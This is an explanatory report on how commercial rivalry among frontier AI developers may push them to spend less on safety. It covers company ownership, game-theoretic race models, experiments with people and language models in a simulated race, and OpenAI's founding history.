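# How competition and commercial incentives drive frontier AI development, and what that means for governing it

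## The argument and the companies it concerns

Frontier AI development is the training of AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each was trained on vast amounts of data, using many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Few organisations can afford this, and as of December 2026 the strongest models come from a handful of American companies, with several Chinese firms trying to catch up. Companies that do this work, called frontier developers, have no common plan for how fast to proceed. Leaders of several of them have warned that the technology could end in catastrophe, but they continue to build it.

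One explanation of that behaviour looks to the companies' situation more than to the character of the people who run them. It has three steps:

1. A few firms compete to build the strongest models.
2. Being ahead brings customers, capital and staff.
3. Each firm therefore moves faster, and takes more risk, than it would if all of them could agree on a pace.

The claim is that rivalry makes each firm move faster and take more risk than it would choose if an agreed pace bound everyone. A firm's speed alone doesn't support this claim, because the firm may move quickly thanks to good engineers or cheap chips. Nobody has observed firms under such an agreed pace, so the evidence has to be indirect: what a firm does when a rival gets close, what it promises to do if others stop, and what happens when several firms try to slow down at once.

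### Externalities and collective action problems

Two ideas from economics sit underneath the argument, and people often run them together.

When a household heats with an old wood stove, its neighbours breathe much of the smoke. Economists call the smoke an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides to act. The household burns more wood than it would if all the smoke stayed indoors. Likewise, if a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, and the developer loses only what courts, customers or regulators later make it pay.

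In a collective action problem, everyone would gain from joint restraint, but each has reason not to hold back alone. At a seated concert, for example, if somebody near the front stands up to see better, the people behind must stand too, until the whole hall is standing with a view no better than before. Anyone who sits down alone sees only backs. Frontier AI developers face the same problem if each would like more time for safety work but expects to lose ground by taking it. Whether they actually face it depends on how valuable a lead is and how much ground a developer loses by being cautious, which researchers try to determine with formal models of races.

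The difference between the race among developers and the risks they impose on outsiders matters for what governments might do. A single AI company without any rivals would still impose those risks. An agreement among all the developers could end the race without removing the risks, because they might settle on a pace that suited them but was still too fast for everybody else.

### The developers in December 2026

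Anthropic, which makes Claude, listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Its share registration document, *Form S-1* (2026), gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Ordinary shareholders have little say, because the seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he regards it as a body for good governance more than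 for AI safety. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*), but neither stake carries a vote.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of its directors and can replace them at any time. When OpenAI adopted this form in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All but one of the Foundation's directors also joined the company's board, so the people supervising the company were at first largely its own directors. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment from Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI plans to list its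 shares in 2027.

Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its votes through special shares, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Both companies can fund AI from advertising revenue, which OpenAI and Anthropic could not do when they started. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, began as Elon Musk's company xAI. It merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, early in 2026 and took its present name in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. SpaceX went public in June. Musk has about 84% of its votes and is negotiating a merger with his car company, Tesla, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

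The leading Chinese developers have more varied owners. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot AI is a start-up with private investors, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a listed internet conglomerate. The British policy institute Chatham House writes of "China's state-directed AI labs". Since the state owns none of these three, the phrase fits better as a description of influence. Beijing can steer private firms through licences, finance and access to chips.

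At all five American companies, a few people hold control, and outside investors cannot vote them out for going slowly. This rules out one simple version of the argument, that impatient shareholders order managers to hurry. If commercial pressure sets the pace, it must come mainly from the companies' need for more money and from suppliers, customers and employees who can go elsewhere.

### What they compete for

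AI developers need computing power first, because without chips they have no model to sell. Anthropic rents much of its supply from Amazon and Google, and has committed to pay each of them well over $100 billion in the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Lichtenberg, it also warned investors that these suppliers may prioritize their own needs or those of "competitors in which they have invested". A developer that expects a shortage has reason to reserve chips early, and then to use them, since it must pay for them either way.

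The evidence that customers follow the best model is suggestive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company's growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after it launched a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). He also credited OpenAI's coding tools and an application for office work. Anthropic's growth slowed in the following quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals' in practical use, but he also mentions customers' trouble with its data retention terms and a possible seasonal dip. The argument predicts this pattern, in which one firm loses ground in the same months that another gains it. However, Anthropic's revenue still rose by nearly half that quarter, so being a few months behind the leader was far from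 ruinous.

The pattern is harder to see in the competition for researchers. OpenAI gave the need to "attract and retain the talent" as one reason for its new structure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta, then struggling to keep up, had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If that is right, a firm that falls behind can still compete for researchers by offering them more money, but only if it is very rich.

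Anthropic listed before OpenAI, but this has not so far shut OpenAI out of funding. Analysts had argued that listing first could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two huge AI offerings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Two weeks before Anthropic listed, however, OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

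The competing companies also depend on one another financially. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through those three companies' cloud marketplaces, where each takes a fee and also sells its own models. Bishop (2026) found in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in a single quarter. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) calls the large companies' stakes hedges on their own AI work.

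A company that hedges so that it profits whoever wins has less need to win itself. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August 2026 the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said publicly that they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier. But such a company also supplies money and chips to several competitors, which keeps more of them in the race. The argument therefore fits OpenAI and Anthropic, whose businesses depend on their models, better than it fits the large companies that finance them.

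Anthropic has come close to arguing that these firms would go slower together than alone. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow its work only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build better ones. A company selling shares has good reason to sound competitive, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates what Anthropic would give up for safety. But the need to reassure investors is itself a commercial pressure.

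### Projects with one authority

Governments have run some large and dangerous technical projects themselves. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The United States government chose its goal and paid for it, and General Leslie Groves of the Army directed it from 1942. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy gave the Apollo programme the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and a single agency, NASA, ran it. Private contractors did much of the building in both projects, but none of them could decide to pursue the bomb or a Moon landing on its own schedule.

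A single authority can pause its work to fix a safety problem. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, NASA flew no crew for about 21 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft. No other American agency was in a position to take its customers or funding during that time. An AI developer that paused for as long could lose both to competitors.

The contrast is limited because both projects were also races, against Germany and then the Soviet Union, so central control at home did not remove competition from abroad. The Manhattan Project also did not slow when its rival dropped out. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort, and he left Los Alamos. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the work went on to the test of July 1945. A project can keep its speed after the competition that justified it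 has ended, which is a reason to take other explanations for the pace of AI development seriously.

### Other explanations of the pace

If rivalry sets the pace, a firm is likely to launch products earlier and cut testing short when a competitor is about to release something, and to take more time when its lead is comfortable. It is also likely to make any promises of restraint conditional on what others do. Internal messages written under pressure would be better evidence of this than public statements, since executives may find it convenient to blame competitors for their decisions.

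Technical momentum is the simplest alternative explanation. More computing power reliably gives better models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's error in predicting text fell smoothly, by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase in efficiently used computing power. On this view, progress follows the supply of chips, and a single developer would have advanced about as fast. This view would be more likely if models improved steadily regardless of how many firms were competing or how close together they were. But the finding doesn't show who buys the computing power or how soon. If firms buy chips early because they fear their competitors, the momentum is partly an indirect result of rivalry.

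The builders' convictions may also help explain the pace of AI development. Google DeepMind's founders started their company in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, when there was almost nothing to sell. OpenAI followed in 2015 as a nonprofit. Belief plainly got the work started, but it is unclear whether it sets the pace now. It can also slow the work, since people who fear losing control of AI want to wait. Those who expect AI to cure diseases, or who think a careful company should get there first, want to hurry, as do accelerationists, who hold that delay does more harm than good.

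A firm that acts on its beliefs even when it loses business by doing so would be evidence of conviction. By August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and OpenAI had paused some development, with no formal agreement between them, which a simple race would not produce. Siegler allows that the companies may have disliked what they saw in their own models, but he also lists less flattering explanations. They may have wanted to shut out newcomers, needed to curb spending before going public, or been short of chips. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what each firm gave up by waiting.

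The remaining possibility is that state policy sets the pace of AI development. Chatham House describes the United States and China as competing for a decisive national advantage, with Washington shielding its industry from regulation and both governments promoting rapid development. If governments set the pace, it should change when they restrict chip exports, place large orders, require tests before release or otherwise change course. American and Chinese firms should also diverge when their governments' policies do. But Chatham House also finds that, outside China, the most consequential decisions are made inside private companies. A government that chooses not to regulate lets those companies set the pace.

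## How a race can lead firms to spend less on safety

Safety work at an AI developer uses the same scarce resources as building a stronger model, chiefly researchers, chips and time. Two more months of testing can delay a release by two months. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, starts from this tradeoff. A firm can easily accept the delay if coming first is worth little, but if it is worth a great deal, a firm that cuts its safety work improves its own position and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut theirs. The result is a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards step by step because each fears losing to the others.

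Whether a race leads firms to spend less on safety depends on what each firm stands to gain and lose. People who agree that the AI companies are competing still disagree about what those gains and losses are.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two firms can each race or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. A firm that builds powerful AI first gains 20 and its rival loses 20, and if both race, each has an even chance of being first. There is also a 5% chance that whoever comes first sets off a catastrophe, in which case each firm loses 180 instead. A firm that races alone therefore expects to gain 10 (95% of 20, minus 5% of 180). Each pair in the table lists firm A's result first.

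| Catastrophe 5% likely | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −28, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, −28 | −9, −9 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. It gets 10 instead of 0 if B pauses, and −9 instead of −28 if B races. The same goes for B, so both race and both end up with −9, although both would have got 0 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after two suspects who each get a lighter sentence by informing on the other but would both do better if both kept quiet. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice.

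Now raise the chance of catastrophe to 20% and change nothing else.

| Catastrophe 20% likely | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −52, −20 |
| **A races** | −20, −52 | −36, −36 |

A firm now does worse by racing alone than by pausing with its rival, so it will pause if it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to race, it will still race, because −36 is better than −52. The game now has two equilibria, and both firms prefer the one in which they pause. This is a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone and will do so if he doubts the others. For an agreement to pause to hold in a stag hunt, each side mainly needs to be sure that the other is complying, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement needs penalties.

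The tables follow a model in a blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. With these stakes, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. The general threshold is W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad catastrophe would be. If D is 99 times W, the threshold is 1%. The post argues against people who treat the race as unstoppable, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. It argues, among other things, that racing makes a party's opponents more likely to race, so no party can treat its opponents' choices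 as already settled.

The same numbers also allow a gloomier reading. If B is racing anyway, A's average loss from the 20% risk of catastrophe is 36 whether A races or stands aside. Because the loss is the same either way, it cancels out of A's comparison and leaves only the fear of coming second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its argument on this cancellation and predicts that the fear of being overtaken will dominate. On that view, warning a firm about a shared disaster does not slow it once it believes that its rival will go ahead.

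The cancellation works only if a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each firm's system has an independent 20% chance of causing the catastrophe. If both firms race, the chance of catastrophe is 36% and each expects to lose about 65. A firm that pauses while its rival races expects to lose 52, so pausing is now the better choice. With these stakes, pausing is better against a racing rival whenever each system's chance of causing the catastrophe exceeds about 11%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much risk one more racer adds. It adds little if the first powerful system determines everything that follows, but a lot if any of several systems might escape control or help somebody build a weapon.

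The stakes in the tables are invented, and making catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good favors the case for restraint. A company, as a business, cannot lose more than everything it owns. Catastrophe can be many times worse than winning is good only for people who also count lives, including their own. The same two firms might therefore face a prisoner's dilemma if only money counts, but a stag hunt if the people who run them also count lives.

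### How careful will the winner be?

A firm that races rather than pauses still decides how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of that decision. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is small.

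The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take first the case where teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They are all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find that *s*, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

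1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and letting another team win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the extra chance of winning is worth ε*se*/μ.
3. With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now less safe by ε. That costs ε/*n*.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*) when μ is smaller than *en*. The probability of disaster is then 1 − *s*, or 1 − μ/(*en*). When μ is equal to or larger than *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

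With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. More teams make disaster more likely because a team gains the same from cutting a corner however many rivals it has, but among five teams it suffers from its own carelessness only one time in five. Lowering enmity to *e* = 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster to 0% with two teams and 60% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more. The table gives the probability of disaster that their formulas yield when μ = 1.

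| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely in every row when the teams know each other's capability. Suppose two fully hostile teams have this knowledge and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win by choosing a level just below 0.3. A fully hostile team gets nothing from losing, so it will take that risk. Its rival stops gaining from lower safety only when the leader drops to 0.2, so the leader's safety level ends up equal to its lead. When the two capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between them is one third, so the winner's safety level also averages one third and disaster follows 67% of the time.

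When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp on safety to make up for their weakness. With two hostile teams, each sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety again averages one third.

The 0% for two moderately hostile teams therefore depends on their ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues defended that assumption in 2013 by arguing that nobody yet knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. The assumption fits less well now that developers publish test scores and can try each other's products, although they can still hide unreleased work. If the last column is the closest to present conditions, the size of the lead matters most, and a developer with a rival close behind will be the least careful.

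The percentages don't describe any real race, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for the AI industry. Some effects can even reverse. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes the outcome safer, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and the best of many teams is seldom weak. The model also assumes that the race ends when one team wins and that only the winner's precautions matter, whereas real developers release one product after another, and a laggard's system can do harm too. It leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes that every gain in safety slows a team down, although some safety work also makes a product easier to sell. Finally, the teams choose once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption in its model of firms that can slow down.

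### Racing for a prize with negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI brings "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. Safety spending also delays AGI, because money or computing power used for safety can't also be used for speed.

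Their first main result is that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Since total resources are fixed, the added danger comes from having more competitors rather than from extra money entering the industry.

The second result is that when the number of firms in a market exceeds a critical size, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, but the firms race anyway. In smaller markets, each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This corresponds to the bottom right-hand corner of the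 stag hunt table, where both firms get −36 and neither can do better by stopping alone.

If this is right, it is consistent for a chief executive to believe that the industry's work is a bad bet for everybody, call for rules that bind all the companies, and keep building as fast as possible in the meantime. Bueno de Mesquita draws roughly that conclusion about executives who ask for regulation. But the model doesn't show that any particular executive reasons this way, since one who only wanted to look responsible would act the same.

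Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but their effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. With few firms in the market, extra resources can lower the risk, because a firm with more to spend can buy more safety as well as more speed. Above the critical number of firms, the effect on risk reverses. The three economists also study mergers, limits on resources and public AI projects, and find that none of these helps in all circumstances.

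In these models, firms take too much risk partly because they are in a contest and partly because much of the harm falls on others (an externality). In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the two effects separately. In the model, a laboratory that speeds up gets the full increase in its own chance of winning but counts only its share of the danger it adds, and each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows. Gan compares racing with the common pace that would be best for the laboratories as a group. Ending only the contest removes over 90% of the extra catastrophe risk if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69% if it carries a 25% chance. The contest accounts for less of the extra risk if the externality is removed first, and averaging the results from the two orders gives 65% and 44%. These figures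 depend on assumed inputs, such as the size of the prize and the speed of racing firms. They also leave out losses to anyone outside the laboratories, so even the common pace could be too fast for the public.

### Experiments with people and language models

Models can show what firms would do if they calculated their best move, but people may not decide that way. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the study. Each played a technology company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also brought a larger immediate reward, with each player earning 2 points that round if both chose it, compared with 1 point if both chose Safe.

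Each race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players tied for the lead split the prize. A winner could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

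Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. For players who stuck to one choice, the two riskier games were stag hunts, in which each player did best by matching the other's choice.

Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing how people behaved in the other two, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. A separate test of each person's appetite for gambling also did not predict how they played.

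After the prediction failed, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence is much weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). When players had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the relationship went in the opposite direction.

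Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition contributed to Unsafe play. People might have chosen Unsafe often even without a rival, because it paid more each round. The setback also hit only the winner, so the experiment leaves out the harm to rivals and bystanders that makes an AI race a public concern. Still, people accepted a large risk to themselves in a game where two cautious players would have done far better, and they became less cautious when their opponent did. That is how a race to the bottom would begin, although companies have boards and legal departments and may behave differently from individuals playing for £2.

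In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with seven language models in place of people. They collected 60 sequences of play from each model and compared the first five rounds with those of the 340 human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
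| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Most of the models used a narrow range of strategies, while people varied widely. The opponent's last move was again the best predictor of a human's next move, but Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that followed it as closely. Some of the other models responded mainly to the stated risk or to the gap between the players.

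It is unclear whether the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. In races with three to five players, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although the theory suggests it should. GPT-5-nano did behave as the paper on human players proposed, choosing Unsafe in 33% of its decisions when it was last and 20% when it led. But the pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk. Because the results change this easily with the wording, they are better evidence of how prompts affect the models than of how races affect safety.

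### Why competition does not usually ruin safety

Drug companies also race to be first, and a few months' lead on a new medicine can be worth a great deal of money. Yet they generally don't sell dangerous medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that in older industries a safety failure hurts the company that caused it. Buyers go elsewhere, victims sue and regulators refuse approval. These forces raise the "bottom" in a race to the bottom to a level that most people accept.

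Competition can benefit the public even when companies would rather avoid it. In a price war, every firm would like the others to stop cutting prices, but customers benefit because the cuts continue. A race that lowers safety is different because many of the people it harms never bought the product. In AI, the outcome depends on how far buyers, courts and regulators hold developers responsible for that harm, and Askell and colleagues found that all three put less pressure on AI developers than on firms in other industries.

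Buyers can penalise a developer only for problems they can detect. A business that uses a model to handle customer queries will soon notice if it makes things up, and will switch to another, but it cannot tell whether the same model might help somebody make a biological weapon. Even a well-informed buyer may not care enough about a risk if the harm falls on somebody else, such as a hospital that is hacked with the help of AI and may not be the developer's customer.

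The courts can in principle make a developer pay for such harm, but only if victims can trace it to that company and the company can afford to pay. A gradual loss of trust in what people read online can't be traced to a single company. A very large disaster would bankrupt the company long before it had compensated everybody, making it what lawyers call judgment-proof. The Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cite an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, more than ten times what Anthropic was worth when it listed its shares. Once the possible damages exceed everything a firm has, increasing them gives it no further financial reason to take care.

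Insurance might help, since an insurer that expected to pay for accidents would charge careless developers more. But Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, and Andrew Freedman argue in Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI risks until governments set clear liability standards.

Regulators have the hardest job of the three. Clinical trials can measure a drug's side effects before it goes on sale, but no test of an AI model is as reliable, because even its developers cannot fully explain its behavior. With so little information, a regulator may be too strict or too lax. Companies can also leave a strict country for another, and the technology may change during the years it takes to write rules. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan calls American regulation of large AI models before their release "anemic", which leaves most of the regulating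 to the courts.

All three forces work best on failures that are frequent, visible and small enough to pay for. Competition should therefore do little harm to the everyday reliability that customers notice, and may even improve it. The pressure to cut spending should fall on precautions against rare and very large harms to outsiders. The problem would be worse if AI advanced in sudden leaps, because a company that gained years on its rivals in one step might get what it wanted before any customer, judge or official could respond.

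Employees and founders care about what their products do to people as well as about profit, and this nearly always pushes towards more caution. Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they treat firms as pure profit-seekers to examine a bad case. They warn that making this assumption can help to make it true. A manager who is convinced that every rival is cutting corners has an excuse to do the same.

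They also caution that being first may not pay. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clearer. Some studies of other industries find that latecomers usually do better. If that holds for AI, firms have less to gain from moving fast, and so less to gain from skimping on safety.

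## OpenAI: a laboratory founded to avoid a race

OpenAI's founders wanted to keep one company, Google, from controlling the most powerful AI. They did not set out to make money, so OpenAI's history shows how competition affects people who start with other aims. Ten years after its founding, OpenAI was among the most valuable private companies in the world, and several of its competitors were laboratories that its former leaders had started.

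### A counterweight to Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, much of which became public through Musk's lawsuit.

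Altman proposed a nonprofit that would own the technology on the world's behalf. Its researchers would earn good money, but their pay would not depend on what they built, and the organisation would support regulation. This removed profit as a reason to hurry, but the laboratory still had to race, because it had to beat Google to be of any use. Altman was reasoning like a firm in the stag hunt that expects its rival to race no matter what.

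The competition for staff began before OpenAI opened. On the day of the announcement, in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. The founders responded by raising each researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to offer even more, because they would either hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind".

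Musk had also insisted on announcing $1 billion in pledges instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. But by OpenAI's own count, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024).

### The cost of keeping up

In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that researchers had learned to link hundreds of graphics processors together for a single experiment, so the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had grown ten- to a hundredfold. OpenAI had 600 processors, and Sutskever wanted 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000.

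Sutskever estimated that OpenAI would need no more than $18 million over the next year, which donors could have covered. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought AGI might require nearly $10 billion of hardware. Talks about a for-profit company broke down that September over who would control it, and OpenAI continued as a nonprofit.

By January 2018, Musk was describing OpenAI as "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, pointed out that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 had been around $250 million, excluding computing power. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. Musk agreed, and left OpenAI's board in February. Brockman had found that wealthy people were somewhat willing to donate but much more willing to invest.

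In March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed to a maximum return, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in charge. The maximum for the first round was 100 times the investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and if the stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor individually, and by 2021 Altman said they were in "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

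OpenAI later explained that without a cap on investors' returns it might chase unlimited gains and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". But a cap changes investors' incentives only when they are close to reaching it. Until then, an investor who can still make a hundredfold gain wants the company to grow and beat its competitors, as any other shareholder would. The cap did more to determine who would receive very large profits than to slow the pursuit of them.

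Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Three years earlier, it had offered OpenAI cheap computing if OpenAI promoted its cloud service, but Musk had refused until Microsoft dropped that condition. Now OpenAI made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling any technology it developed short of AGI. OpenAI explained at the time that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license a technology but didn't have to. OpenAI later did build a product of its own, ChatGPT, which more than 500 million people were using by May 2025.

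OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, argues that the company had to make the 2019 change because, without more capital, richer companies with no commitment to safety would have overtaken it. As evidence, the letter cites the growth in computing power between GPT-1 and GPT-3, which was released two years later, in 2020, and needed over 17,000 times as much. The letter should be read as advocacy, since it also puts the cost of GPT-3 in the billions, more than OpenAI had raised by then. The emails are better evidence because the people writing them were trying to persuade one another, not a regulator, and they support the letter's main point.

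OpenAI needed billions only because it wanted to keep up with Google. A laboratory that studied safety on smaller models could have run on donations. OpenAI rejected that approach in its April 2018 Charter, arguing that safety and policy work alone "would be insufficient" to influence how AGI turned out.

### The promise to stop competing

In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

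OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or appoint anyone to decide whether a competitor met the conditions, so it would have to judge for itself, at the moment when it had most to lose by saying yes. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the promise amounts to a declaration of low enmity, since OpenAI would count some rivals' success as nearly as good as its own. But OpenAI's founders felt no such goodwill towards DeepMind, the company they most expected to lose to. Musk feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman worried that its head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". The promise might therefore never have covered DeepMind.

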